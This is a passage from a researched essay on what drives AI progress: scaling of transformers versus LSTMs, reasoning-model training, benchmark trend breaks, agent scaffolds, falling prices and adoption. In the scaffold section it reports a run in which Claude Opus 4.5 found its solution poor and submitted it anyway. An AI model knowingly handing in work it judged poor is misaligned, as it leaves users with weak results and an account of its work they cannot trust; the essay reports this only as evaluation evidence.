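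The LSTMs may also have been at a disadvantage because researchers spent years learning how to scale transformers well, and few have tried to do the same for LSTMs. The team accepts that better settings might narrow the gap. They also used a plain LSTM of a kind available in 2012, and recurrent networks have improved since. In *xLSTM Scaling Laws* (2025), a modern descendant of the LSTM reaches a lower loss than transformers for the same training compute. The transformer was the first design of its kind to scale so well in practice, but other designs may have been able to as well.

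The study included no experiments on post-training or on datasets, although data can also change the exponents. This limits what it can explain about the period since 2023, especially recent gains that came without much growth in training compute.

A critic of Byrnes's essay also complained that the team had tested six innovations when the field had produced more than 40. One of the researchers replied that the disputed advances, such as the Muon optimizer and newer methods for long contexts, fell outside the period the team was trying to explain.

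### Byrnes's breakdown and the nanochat check

Byrnes relies on Gundlach and colleagues for much of his breakdown. He thinks better learning algorithms, apart from the transformer and Chinchilla scaling, have contributed less than 10× since 2018, or about 30% a year. He reaches this by allowing 3× for mixture-of-experts, up to 1.5× for five smaller changes combined, and 2× for inventions the study left out. He puts the methods that made long contexts practical in a separate category. He thinks they are probably very important but doesn't know how to measure them.

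He then checked whether his account could explain nanochat, the model that matches GPT-2 for about a 600th of the price seven years later. His suggested breakdown is:

| Source of the saving | Factor |
|---|---|
| Cheaper hardware | 6× |
| Better learning algorithms | 5× |
| Optimisation for particular hardware | 2.5× |
| Better data | 8× |

The product is 600×. Only the hardware figure comes from a measured trend. Byrnes chose the other figures because they seemed plausible and fitted the total, so the check shows only that his account is possible.

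The size of the other three factors in Byrnes's table depends on the hardware estimate. Andrej Karpathy, who made nanochat, also reproduced the largest GPT-2 model in 2024 for $672. In explaining that saving, Gundlach estimates that the hardware cost of the same computation fell about 10× in five years. Using 10× instead of 6× in Byrnes's table would reduce the combined effect of the other three factors from 100× to 60×. GPT-2's original training run is also poorly documented, and estimates of how many times it went through its training text range from 12 to 100.

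Both models are transformers, so the comparison leaves out the gain from the transformer itself, the largest idea in Gundlach and colleagues' study. The remaining progress looks like refinement. If Byrnes's hardware figure is right, better algorithms, optimisation and data made training about 100 times cheaper in seven years, or nearly 2× a year, without a new architecture. Byrnes guesses that data contributed the most.

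### Compute at the frontier, technique in small models

Mertens and colleagues compared finished models and found that how much progress came from a few large ideas depends on which models one looks at. The best early model in their data, Meta's Llama 2 70B, scored 30% on MMLU-Pro after a correction for guessing. The best late one, OpenAI's GPT-4.5, scored 85% with nearly 5,000 times as much training compute.

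The researchers measure scores in log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of right answers to wrong ones. On that scale, GPT-4.5 scored 2.5 points higher than Llama 2 70B. Compute contributed 2.9 points, progress shared across the field 0.7, and company-specific techniques 0.3. These gains were partly offset by a loss of 1.3 points, because GPT-4.5 used its compute less efficiently compared with OpenAI's other models than Llama 2 70B did compared with Meta's. They conclude that compute explains 80–90% of performance at the frontier.

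Small models improved for other reasons. The compute that major developers needed to reach a low score of 15% fell fiftyfold from Google's Flan-UL2 to Nvidia's later Minitron 4B. That cut should have lowered the score by 1.4 points, but shared progress added 0.7 points and company technique added 0.8. Company technique can include distillation, so some of this gain still depends on somebody's large training run.

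The estimate of compute's share of frontier gains may be too high. The main formula assumes that every tenfold increase in compute adds 0.79 points, whatever the size of the model. When the researchers fitted it only to the larger models from major developers, they got 0.47. GPT-4.5's compute was 3.7 tenfold increases above Llama 2 70B's, so at the lower rate compute would account for 1.7 of the 2.5 points, or about 70%. The figure for GPT-4.5's compute is also an outside estimate, though compute remained the main driver of frontier gains when the researchers removed such estimates. The researchers left out reasoning models because they had no data on the compute those models use while answering.

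Their result fits the third position better than it first appears to. Modern language models are mostly transformers, so "compute" in this dataset largely means compute applied to an idea from 2017. The formula also uses a single efficiency multiplier per period for models of every size, so it will tend to count any benefit that grows with scale as a benefit of compute. Mertens's team and Gundlach's may therefore be describing the same progress in different terms.

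Mertens and colleagues also found no statistically significant change in the effect of compute between late 2022 and early 2025. If a new idea whose benefit depends on scale had spread across the field, it might have changed this effect, although the test could easily have missed an idea used in only a few frontier models.

### What larger experiments would settle

The most useful experiment would be to train LSTMs with about 10²⁰ FLOP, over a thousand times more than in the original runs. According to the fitted curves, a modern transformer should match such an LSTM with about 90 times less compute. That figure would be about 50 if the gap between the exponents is a quarter smaller than estimated, and about 180 if it is a quarter larger. A few well-tuned runs could therefore considerably narrow the 485×–35,860× range. If the transformer's advantage turned out to have stopped growing, the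 missing efficiency would have to come from data or from many smaller inventions.

Repeating the ablations at several larger sizes would show whether the small changes are as minor as they seem, since some of them may mainly help large runs.

Larger tests should also vary the data. *Pretraining Progress Is Mostly Data* proposes repeating its comparison of old and new datasets at larger scales, to see whether data or model design gains more from extra compute. Forethought cites a paper which found that filtering data helps less as compute grows, until it is best not to filter at all. If that holds for other improvements in data, a few scalable ideas would account for more of the progress at the frontier than small experiments suggest.

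Ho would also like to see what researchers find when their compute is limited. If they still found large gains, the link between past progress and growing compute would be due more to where researchers chose to look. Reinforcement learning is harder to test in these ways. Forethought expects the benefits of reinforcement learning to grow with scale, because a model has to succeed at a task sometimes before training can reinforce the success. But nobody has published a curve for it like the one for transformers and LSTMs.

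## Whether reasoning models were a breakthrough

Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, are the latest serious candidate for a research breakthrough. Gundlach and colleagues' study covers 2012 to 2023, before these models appeared, but there are enough test scores from before and after their release to estimate their effect.

### How developers train a reasoning model

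The developer starts with a pre-trained model, usually trains it on some worked solutions, and then runs a cycle of reinforcement learning:

1. Give the model a problem whose answer a program can check, such as a mathematics question or a coding task with tests.
2. Have it write several attempts, each with its working and a final answer.
3. Check each answer automatically and give the attempt a reward, such as 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one.
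4. Adjust the parameters to make the text of the better attempts more likely and the text of the worse ones less likely.
5. Repeat with other problems.

GRPO, a method that DeepSeek published in 2024, compares each attempt with the others on the same problem. The attempt's score is

A = (r − m) / s,

where r is its reward, m is the group's average reward and s is the standard deviation. If two of eight attempts are right, each of those scores about +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If all eight fail, none is better than average and the model learns nothing, so the method needs a model that already succeeds sometimes.

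The checker tests only the final answer, so nobody has to teach the model how to reason. Habits such as testing a result or abandoning a bad approach become more common because attempts that include them succeed more often.

Working for longer helps partly because a transformer does a roughly fixed amount of arithmetic per token. A model that answers at once has to solve the whole problem with very little arithmetic, while one that writes out its steps can do more and reread its intermediate results. It can also catch mistakes. If a model gets each step of a 20-step problem right 95% of the time, it will get all 20 right only 36% of the time. If it finds and fixes four-fifths of its mistakes, that rises to 82%.

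### From o1 to R1

OpenAI released the first reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, on 12 September 2024. On problems from the programming contest site Codeforces, o1-preview beat 62% of human competitors and GPT-4o beat 11%, according to *Reasoning models, beginning with OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1, transformed the industry*. The full o1 followed in December. It scored 142.7 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale, while the latest GPT-4o scored 129.4.

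DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025, with its weights and a description of its training. R1 scored 139.7 on the index, above o1-preview and three points below o1. By the end of February, Google and Anthropic also had reasoning models. Even so, The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that o1 led the index for just over three months, the second-longest lead, behind GPT-4's.

### A gain of about ten times

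*Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* (Ho and Berg, 2025) estimated o1's compute-equivalent gain over GPT-4o. Ho and Berg fitted an S-shaped curve to the scores and pre-training compute of OpenAI's GPT models, then read off the compute at which the curve reached o1's score. The gain was about 9× on GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions. Across that test and two mathematics tests, with several pairs of models, the gain was roughly 10×, though it could be anywhere from 1× to 100×. Reasoning training probably added less than 20% to the compute used.

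Ho and Berg used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which can answer with or without extended thinking, to separate the effect of reasoning training from that of longer answers. They assumed that the model was Claude 3.5 Sonnet with reasoning training added, and found that the two effects were about equal. Because the gains multiply, splitting a 10× gain equally gives about 3.2× each. The gain from longer answers requires more computation each time the model uses extended thinking, which made it write 10 to 20 times as many tokens.

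The estimate could be too low because newer GPT models also had better pre-training methods, and the curve includes their benefit in the effect of compute. This overstates how much extra compute helps, so GPT-4o appears to need less of it to match o1.

Ho and Berg think the gain was plausibly larger than the transformer's on these tests. That depends on the scale at which the two are compared, since Gundlach and colleagues put the transformer's gain at 352× for large training runs. Expressing the gain as a multiple of compute also works less well here. Some of the larger gains imply a pre-training run that would need more text than exists, so no developer could have reached the same result with compute alone. This partly supports the view in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* that reasoning doesn't fit an efficiency scale.

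Reasoning improved scores on most of the benchmarks that Ho and Berg examined, usually by more than five percentage points, and only about 10% showed essentially no improvement. It barely helped with creative writing or with guessing where a photo was taken. But most benchmarks have checkable answers, so the share of real work that benefited could be much smaller.

### When did progress speed up?

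Two measures of general progress have risen faster since 2024.

| Measure | Slower trend | Faster trend |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index | 6 points a year, models without reasoning | 14 points a year, reasoning models |
| METR's time horizon at 50% success | Doubles every 196 days, 2019–2025 | Doubles every 89 days, since 2024 |

The time-horizon figures are from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026). A doubling time of 196 days makes the horizon 3.6 times longer each year, and one of 89 days makes it about 17 times longer. The 89-day figure is uncertain because METR's previous set of tasks gave 109 days, or about 10 times longer each year, and METR corrected an error in its calculations a few weeks after publishing *Time Horizon 1.1*.

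Some estimates date the change to before reasoning models existed. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found a break in the index in April 2024, with a 90% interval that ends in August, a few weeks before o1-preview appeared. *I'm confused by the change in the METR trend* describes a similar test on time horizons, which repeatedly removed a random fifth of the data and usually found a break in spring 2024, although Epoch AI's own analysis of time horizons put it in October. In the discussion, one commenter suggested that developers had started reinforcement learning on checkable tasks before o1, since Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, had kept up well with o1 on software work.

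The method may also explain the early dates. Epoch AI fitted two straight lines that had to meet, so if scores jumped in September 2024 and then rose more steeply, the bend would have to come before the jump for the second line to reach the new level. The index data from September 2026 are consistent with this explanation. When o1-preview came out, the trend line for reasoning models was nearly five points above the line for other models. If both lines are extended backwards, they cross in about February 2024, seven months before anyone could use a reasoning model.

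In Epoch AI's April 2026 analysis, fitting two separate lines predicted later scores best on the three measures that had accelerated. This is good evidence of a change around the arrival of reasoning models, but it doesn't isolate the cause, because developers also expanded reinforcement learning and used more compute on answers during the same months. The fourth measure showed no acceleration. This may be because it allows a model only five attempts at submitting working code and no outside tools, conditions that recent training hasn't focused on, or because there was only about a year of earlier data to compare.

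### Will the faster pace last?

Scores jumped by nearly five points, equal to about nine months of progress at the old rate, and then kept rising more than twice as fast as before. A one-time gain from a new method could explain the jump, but not the faster rise that followed.

In *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster at the AI Futures Project, thought companies had been increasing reinforcement-learning compute very quickly since 2024 and would have to slow down once it made up most of their training compute. For example, if reinforcement learning starts at 1% of the cost of pre-training, increasing it a hundredfold only doubles the total cost. The next tenfold increase multiplies the total by 5.5, which takes about a year if training compute grows 5× annually. So Kokotajlo expected progress to start returning to its long-run average around the end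 of 2025, or whenever reinforcement learning came to dominate training compute.

*METR Time Horizons*, an essay from early 2026, predicted a similar slowdown in 2026 or 2027. It calculated that two years of doubling every 3.5 months, instead of every seven, would leave time horizons about ten times longer than they would otherwise have been. Horizons can keep that lead permanently after the speed-up ends.

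The faster pace could also last. Developers might keep finding new kinds of tasks for reinforcement learning, or the better models might speed up research enough to make up for smaller gains from training.

### What happened in 2026

The index shows no slowdown up to the summer of 2026. The best score rose by about 15 points a year both from o1-mini to GPT-5 in August 2025 and from GPT-5 to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. By mid-August, no model had beaten Fable 5 and the trend line was two points above its score, but Epoch AI's figures show that a gap of that size is well within the usual scatter. The data end before the autumn's releases.

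Time horizons also grew quickly, until they became too long for METR to measure well. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives 4 minutes for GPT-4, 40 minutes for o1, 3 hours for GPT-5 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. The confidence interval for Opus 4.6 is 5 to 66 hours. Growth looked less dramatic at 80% success. One commenter on *METR Time Horizons* thought the 80% trend had returned to its earlier slope after o3, which OpenAI released in April 2025, as Kokotajlo's explanation would predict.

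Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, was clearly above the earlier trend. On Anthropic's own version of the index, it gained in two months about as much as earlier models had gained in six. Anthropic estimated that the trend had become 1.9 or 4.3 times as steep, depending on where it placed the break. It credited the gains it could identify to human research but kept the details secret, so outsiders can't tell whether they came from reinforcement learning or something else, such as larger or better pre-training. Opus 4.7, which came out nine days later, was back on the earlier trend. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* added an early version of Mythos Preview in May with a warning that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable, so time horizons can't show how far ahead it was.

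METR's autumn investigation at Anthropic provides better evidence of a lasting speed-up. It found that scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8, as quoted in TheZvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause. It attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to the use of AI in research, but was very uncertain about that estimate, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR also warned that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would exaggerate the speed-up.

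Overall progress therefore didn't slow when Kokotajlo expected it to. He may still have been right about reinforcement learning, if its gains shrank while help from AI and other improvements made up for the loss. Companies don't publish enough about how they divide their compute for outsiders to check.

AI may also have improved less at real work than on tests. Naam reports in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the length of tasks AI completed with 80% success inside OpenAI grew far more slowly from June to October 2026 than METR's trend would predict.

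### New idea or good engineering?

People who call reasoning models an engineering improvement can point out that researchers were already using reinforcement learning, step-by-step answers and automatic checkers before o1. Davidson and colleagues had also shown in 2023 that extra compute at answer time could help a lot. DeepSeek caught up with o1 in four months, which suggests that o1 didn't depend on anything very hard to discover.

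But if using older techniques ruled out a breakthrough, the transformer would not count as one either, since attention predated it. Fast copying by rivals is also weak evidence that the idea was minor. They knew from o1 that the approach worked, while OpenAI's researchers had to find that out themselves.

Reasoning training also gave developers a new way to use compute. GPT-4.5, OpenAI's very large model of February 2025, scored 137.6 on the index without reasoning, five points below o1. GPT-5 later scored 150. According to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, OpenAI trained it with less compute than GPT-4.5 by concentrating on post-training a smaller model.

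This is enough to call reasoning training a research breakthrough, if a fairly narrow one at first. Much of what followed looks like engineering, with more practice problems, better checkers and larger runs. This refinement kept progress fast for almost two years after o1, which supports the case for steady improvement. But the trend for models without reasoning, extended to June 2026, reaches only about 144, compared with Fable 5's 162.5, which supports the case for breakthroughs. That gap probably overstates the contribution of the original idea, because without it developers would have worked harder on other methods.

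### Who saw it coming?

OpenAI's researchers had more than a year's head start, counting from the early results that Pachocki describes. One of them, Tworek, now doubts that the same approach is enough.

Outsiders had little warning of reasoning models from the public trend, and even the first release didn't stand out much. In September 2024, o1-preview was about three points above the trend for earlier models, within the 90% range for the next leading model. In December, the full o1 was above that range and about 16 months ahead of the trend. These comparisons make forecasting look easier than it was at the time, because Epoch AI drew the trend later with more data.

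Measuring the change took longer still. Ho and Berg published their estimate 11 months after o1-preview, and Epoch AI's first test for a break in the index used models released up to December 2025. Ho and Berg correctly expected large gains from reasoning to continue for at least another year.

Forecasters who knew about the method could still underestimate the pace of progress. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, predicted a 24-hour time horizon by the end of the year. A month later, Opus 4.6 had reached an estimated 12 hours, and in *Revisiting a prediction ten months early* (2026) she raised her guess to over 100 hours. In January she had allowed for some acceleration but given a lot of weight to the slower trend since 2019.

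A forecaster who waits for a clear break in the trend may therefore recognise the next breakthrough a year late. With reasoning models, the earlier signs were a much better second version within about three months and a successful copy by a rival within about four. Reasoning training also used very little compute at first, which left a lot of room to expand it. A single outstanding model is a weaker sign. After Mythos Preview, for example, Anthropic's next release was back on the earlier trend.

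## How much tools, scaffolds and lower prices add to a model

Unlike reasoning training, better tools, better scaffolds and lower prices improve a product without changing the model's parameters. When researchers run the same model in different scaffolds, its scores differ by anywhere from no measurable amount to nearly 50 percentage points. The cost of reaching a given test score has been falling about 13-fold a year, but much of that fall comes from new models, so a forecaster can't simply add it to progress in training.

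### What a scaffold does during one task

Suppose a user asks a coding assistant to fix a bug. The scaffold runs a loop:

1. It sends the model a prompt with the request, general instructions, a list of tools and the history of the task so far.
2. The model replies with text, and the scaffold works out whether the reply is a request for a tool, a final answer or a formatting mistake.
3. If the model asked for a tool, the scaffold runs it, for example by opening a file or running the tests, and adds the output to the history.
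4. If the history is getting too long for the context window, the scaffold shortens it, often by summarising earlier steps.
5. The loop repeats until the model submits an answer or the budget runs out.

At each step, the model can use only the information from earlier steps that the scaffold includes in its input. If a summary leaves out an important error message, even a very good model can't respond to it.

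Scaffolds differ in what they add to this loop. ReAct adds almost nothing. Before each action, METR's Triframe has one copy of the model suggest a strategy, several copies propose actions, and several more rate the proposals. It then carries out only the highest-rated action. OpenAI's coding product, Codex, is close to the simple loop but has a better file editor. Anthropic's Claude Code lets the model start helper agents to search the code or plan the next steps.

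### Commercial products against simple scaffolds

METR (2026) found no clear advantage for the coding products Claude Code and Codex over general research scaffolds, despite the work companies have put into those products. It measured the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 in both ReAct and Claude Code, and of GPT-5 in both Triframe and Codex, then resampled the results many times to see how often each scaffold came out ahead. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the samples. Codex beat Triframe in only 14.5%, though the difference was not statistically significant. Quadrupling Claude Code's budget to 32 million tokens barely changed its result.

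One likely reason is that the products are built to work with a user. GPT-5 in Codex often ended its runs by reporting to a user, though there was none, and offering to do more. In one run, Opus 4.5 in Claude Code made a four-step plan, found at the last step that its solution was poor, and submitted it anyway. A user could have told it to try again. METR's tests were run without a user, so they may understate how useful the products are to customers.

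### Where changing the scaffold matters more

Other comparisons find much larger effects. Epoch AI concluded from SWE-bench Verified, a checked version of SWE-bench, that scaffolds affect weaker models most. In *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) collected results from public leaderboards, including one for SWE-bench Pro, a harder set of software tasks. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026) used questions that require a general assistant to search and use tools, and predicted a gap of at least 10 points for at least one model. *Mingbird* (2026), a paper about a different scaffold, reports a largest gap of 28 points. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) tested three models in four scaffolds on simulated customer service for a shop.

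| Test | Model | Largest change from the scaffold alone | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | GPT-5 | 11 points | Epoch AI |
| SWE-bench Verified | Kimi K2 Thinking | 15 points | Epoch AI |
| SWE-bench Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 | 9.5 points | Zhang and colleagues |
| SWE-bench Verified Mini | o4-mini | Nearly 48 points | Zhang and colleagues |
| GAIA | Most affected of five models | 28 points | *Mingbird* |
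| Customer service | GPT-4o | 27 points | *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* |

Some of these numbers are weaker evidence than they appear. The customer-service test had only 15 tasks, each attempted once, so 27 points is a difference of four tasks. The gap of nearly 48 points comes from comparing SWE-agent, a scaffold for software work, with a general-purpose one. GPT-5 scored 46% with one of these scaffolds and 12% with the other. This is good evidence that a badly matched scaffold can greatly lower a model's score, but it doesn't show that an excellent scaffold can raise the score far above what a decent one achieves. METR compared scaffolds that all worked reasonably well, which probably explains much of the disagreement.

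### Does the scaffold matter more than the model?

Zhang and colleagues think that on long tasks, the scaffold often affects scores more than the choice of model does, at least among leading models of similar ability. On SWE-bench Pro, six such models scored within 4.9 points of each other in the same scaffold, while Opus 4.5 gained 9.5 points when moved to Claude Code. But a small spread is expected among models selected for similar ability, and some of the paper's other figures come from companies reporting on their own scaffolds.

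They also said that an experiment varying both models and scaffolds would refute their claim if it found that the models mattered more. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) later ran three models in three scaffolds on 642 tasks. The choice of model explained 2.7% of the variance in whether a run succeeded, and the choice of scaffold explained 0.3%. Both shares are small because task difficulty explained far more, at 32%. The scaffold made a larger difference for one model, Inkling, which scored 5.8 to 7.5 points lower in one scaffold than in the other two.

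Gundlach, Brown and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion using the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which records the accuracy and cost of 18 models in different scaffolds. After they adjusted for price and each benchmark's difficulty, scaffolds explained more of the variation than models did. However, most of their comparisons use the same general-purpose scaffold as the baseline. They call the work a first pass and say a different baseline could change the results a lot.

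The studies also differ on whether scaffolds change how models rank. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* cites an evaluation of 33 scaffolds in which scores shifted but the order of the models stayed stable, while *Mingbird* cites an evaluation of 66 configurations in which the order reversed. Scaffolds can probably change the order of closely matched models, but probably can't close the gap between generations. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of agent design, reports that replacing Claude 3.5 Sonnet with Claude Opus 4 in the same scaffold raised the share of software bugs fixed from 49.0% to 73.2%.

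Scaffolds can have a larger effect on cost. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, the model Kimi K3 used 1.3 million tokens per solved task in one scaffold and 2.6 million in another, although GLM-5.3 used about the same number in all three scaffolds. In the most extreme HAL cases, a specialised scaffold reached the same accuracy for about a hundredth of the cost.

### How the next model absorbs a scaffold's gains

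In 2023, Davidson and colleagues estimated that most of the techniques they surveyed were worth more than a fivefold increase in training compute, and that many were worth more than a twentyfold increase. LATS, an agent scaffold, was worth more than a tenfold increase on short programming problems, but cost about 80 times as much to run. Davidson and colleagues based their estimates on other researchers' published results, usually on one kind of task, and they didn't know how much several techniques would add if combined.

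Some of those gains no longer exist as separate improvements. Asking a model to think step by step gave a gain of more than 9× on many benchmarks. Developers now train reasoning models to do this without being asked, so the instruction adds little. When Epoch AI tried different prompts and sampling settings with a recent reasoning model on GPQA Diamond, the model scored between 74% and 80%, a range within the normal variation for such a small test.

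Something similar may be happening with scaffolds. GPT-4o fixed 23.2% of software bugs in one scaffold and 38.8% in another, whereas recent Claude Opus models ranged only from 73.2% to 77.6% across scaffolds. Opus's higher scores left less room to improve, but that doesn't fully explain the difference, since the better scaffold roughly doubled GPT-4o's odds of success and raised Opus's by about a quarter. The Opus figures also mix versions 4 and 4.5, so the scaffold's effect may be even smaller.

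Zhang and colleagues doubt that models will make scaffolds unnecessary. They point out that Anthropic redesigned parts of Claude Code as its models improved instead of just removing them, and that an automated search for a better scaffold raised GPT-5.4's score on a test of command-line work from 69.7% to 77.0%. In the HAL study, Gundlach and colleagues also expect scaffolds to stay important. Anthropic can train Claude inside Claude Code and adjust the two together, which an outside company can't easily copy. If that works, Claude would do less well in a different scaffold, and Claude Code would do less well with a different model.

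Absorption makes it risky to add scaffold gains to a forecast of model progress. Suppose an old model scores 40% in an old scaffold and 50% in a new one, while a new model scores 60% in the old scaffold and 62% in the new one. A forecaster who measured each improvement separately would add 10 and 20 points to the original 40% and predict 70%. The actual score is 62%, because the new model can already do most of what the new scaffold was designed to help with.

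### What a fixed-model test would have to show

A useful test would run models of different ages in scaffolds of different ages, several times each. *MedicalHarness* (2026), a study of agents on medical tasks, gives a formula for separating the effects:

score = μ + α + β + γ + ε

Here μ is the average score, α is the model's effect and β is the scaffold's. The interaction γ is how much better or worse a model does in a particular scaffold than the separate effects predict, and ε is the variation between repeated runs.

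Showing that scaffolds are an independent source of progress would require this year's best scaffold to beat last year's by more than ε on the same old model. It would also have to beat last year's scaffold on a new model, because otherwise the new model has already absorbed the gain. The tasks should be ones the scaffold's designers haven't seen, since some of the specialised scaffolds in the HAL data may be tuned to their own benchmarks. The runs should also have equal budgets, because when a scaffold makes five attempts and picks the best, part of its advantage comes from spending more money.

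Gundlach and colleagues say the HAL data can't show how scaffolds have improved over time. The evidence therefore supports the claim that scaffolds matter, but not any estimate of how much they improve each year.

### How quickly prices fall

*AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) summarises Epoch AI's research on the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games. That cost fell by about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. It reflects the number of tokens a model uses as well as the price per token, so a model with cheap tokens has no advantage if it needs far more of them.

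In Roodman and Bye's example from GPQA Diamond, the price fell much faster than average. OpenAI's o3 could score 75% for about 30 cents a question, and just under 18 months later GPT-5.6 Luna could do so for 0.04 cents. The price fell 725-fold, or about 80× a year, whereas the average rate would have produced a 47-fold drop. The 75% is adjusted for guessing and equals 81.25% of answers correct, as Pplware's *Nem a eletricidade, nem as baterias*, a Portuguese news article, explains. Roodman and Bye put o3's release in January 2025, but Epoch AI's capability data list it as April, which would make the annual rate of decline even steeper.

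The price of a given level of performance falls fastest when that level is new, at about 75× a year. Two years later, the decline has slowed to 4.7× a year. Roodman and Bye suggest that the first company to reach a level can charge extra until rivals catch up. If so, some of the early drop comes from shrinking profit margins. One reader of their article raised the opposite problem, that AI companies lose money and investors are paying part of the customer's bill.

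*The Price of Progress* estimates that prices fall more slowly, by 5× to 10× a year. It attributes a threefold part of this to better algorithms, but even that part is hard to separate from progress in training. For example, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that GPT-6.2 Sol, the cheaper of two new models, outscored the older GPT-6 Astra on a test of everyday tasks at about one-seventh of the cost. OpenAI had to make a better model to offer customers this price cut.

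Price lists can also be misleading. OpenAI set GPT-6.2 Astra's token prices 20% below its predecessor's, but the new model scored higher on a test of professional work at less than a third of the cost. The rest of the saving must come from using fewer tokens and from a 60% discount on cached input, which is text the model has already processed. That discount matters for agents because their scaffolds resend much of the same history at every step.

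The best available model doesn't necessarily get cheaper. Tom's Hardware's *Frontier AI faces pricing reckoning as token volume explodes 25-fold* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.1 cost $3.69 per task on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, compared with $3.14 for Fable 5.

### Using lower prices to buy more attempts

A lower price doesn't make a single run any better, but it lets a customer pay for more runs. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability p, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is

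1 − (1 − p)^n.

Suppose a model solves a problem in 1% of attempts, and a customer can afford one attempt. If the price falls by a factor of 13 each year, the same budget buys 13 attempts after one year and 169 after two. The chance that at least one succeeds rises to 12% and then to 82%, even though the model's success rate per attempt is still 1%.

Extra attempts at a problem help only if the customer can recognise a right answer, for example with a set of tests or a proof checker. Attempts by the same model also tend to fail for the same reasons, so the gain is usually smaller than it would be if the attempts were independent. If the model can't solve the problem at all, more attempts don't help.

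Falling prices also make expensive scaffolds practical. LATS cost about 80 times as much as a simple prompt. If prices fell 13-fold a year, LATS would cost as much after about 20 months as the simple prompt did at the start.

Heavier spending does not explain most of the recent growth in time horizons, though. Redwood Research found that horizons still doubled about every three months under strict cost limits. Epoch AI has warned that prices may fall more slowly in future, because a model probably needs some minimum number of parameters to do a given task.

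### Ten thousand agents on one problem

In September 2026, OpenAI used a very large number of agents to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, the question of whether the standard equations of fluid motion can break down. The agents proved that a fluid starting at rest can reach infinite speed under a smooth outside force, and a computer checked the proof.

OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes how AI agents solved the problem. About 10,000 agents worked at the same time, using an internal model much more capable than GPT-6 Astra. Some groups tried to prove that the equations always behave well, and others tried to prove the opposite. OpenAI's researchers encouraged the groups to try different approaches, then used Codex to collect the most useful ideas and pass them on. The agents found the solution after 88 hours, having sent 2.7 million messages and produced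 about 130 billion tokens.

Simon Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about language models, calculated that the 300 billion tokens OpenAI used across all the problems it tried would cost $15 million at GPT-6 Astra's public prices. The tokens used on Navier–Stokes would cost about $6.5 million at those prices, and about $85 million at prices 13 times higher. Nobody outside the company knows what the internal model costs to run, but Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that executives put the cost of solving the problem in the "millions of dollars".

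OpenAI hasn't published a comparison that would show how much of the result was due to the model. Such a comparison would test whether 100 agents with the same model, or 10,000 agents with GPT-6 Astra, could have found the proof. The formula for repeated attempts doesn't help, because these agents shared their work. OpenAI also switched to a further-trained version of the model during the run, so the model and the organisation of the agents changed together.

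The best evidence on whether the Navier–Stokes problem needed so many agents comes from the same project. Nearly 100 agents took about 50 hours to solve a similar problem for the Euler equations, which leave out viscosity, so the model could do research of this kind with a hundredth as many agents. But the Navier–Stokes agents started their 88 hours of work with the Euler solution, which OpenAI gave them, and their problem may still have needed the larger group.

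### Slow adoption or missing abilities?

AI has affected the economy less than its test scores would suggest, even though better scaffolds and lower prices ought to make it more useful. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, the Princeton computer scientists whose group created HAL, argue that this is because building products and changing organisations is slow. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they treat inventing methods, building products and adopting those products as separate stages. They compare AI with electricity, which took decades to transform factories because owners had to redesign the buildings and the work around it. On this view, today's models could become far more valuable even if nobody trained a better one.

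Patel disagrees. In a 2025 essay, he wrote that he had spent over a hundred hours trying to build small language-model tools for his podcast, with mediocre results because the models couldn't learn from his corrections. He later argued that people use slow adoption to excuse abilities the models lack. He reasoned that companies often hire people who know nothing about the business, and that an AI with the abilities of a good employee should be easier to take on, since it could read the company's files in minutes and be copied once trained.

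His comparison is a good argument against blaming everything on cautious managers. It is less convincing for jobs where someone has to answer for mistakes, because companies and courts know how to deal with a careless employee but are still working out what to do about a careless agent. Both sides think current models are too unreliable for much real work. They disagree mainly about whether better products, such as a scaffold that keeps good notes, can fix this or whether it requires a model that learns continually.

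The rapid growth in use partly supports Patel. Tom's Hardware reports that token use rose more than 25-fold in a year as prices fell, which would be unlikely if customers adopted everything slowly. But tokens measure consumption, not useful output, and agents use many of them even when they fail. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, the typical failed run produced 1.6 to 2 times as many tokens as the typical successful one.

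Falling prices may also help the economy less than they improve benchmark results. Another reader of Roodman and Bye's article pointed out that real work includes retries, checks and a person who approves the result. If the AI's part of a task costs $1 and the person's checking costs $20, a 13-fold cut in the AI's price lowers the total from $21 to about $20.08, a saving of 4%. A more reliable model, or a scaffold that makes its work easier to check, would save much more.

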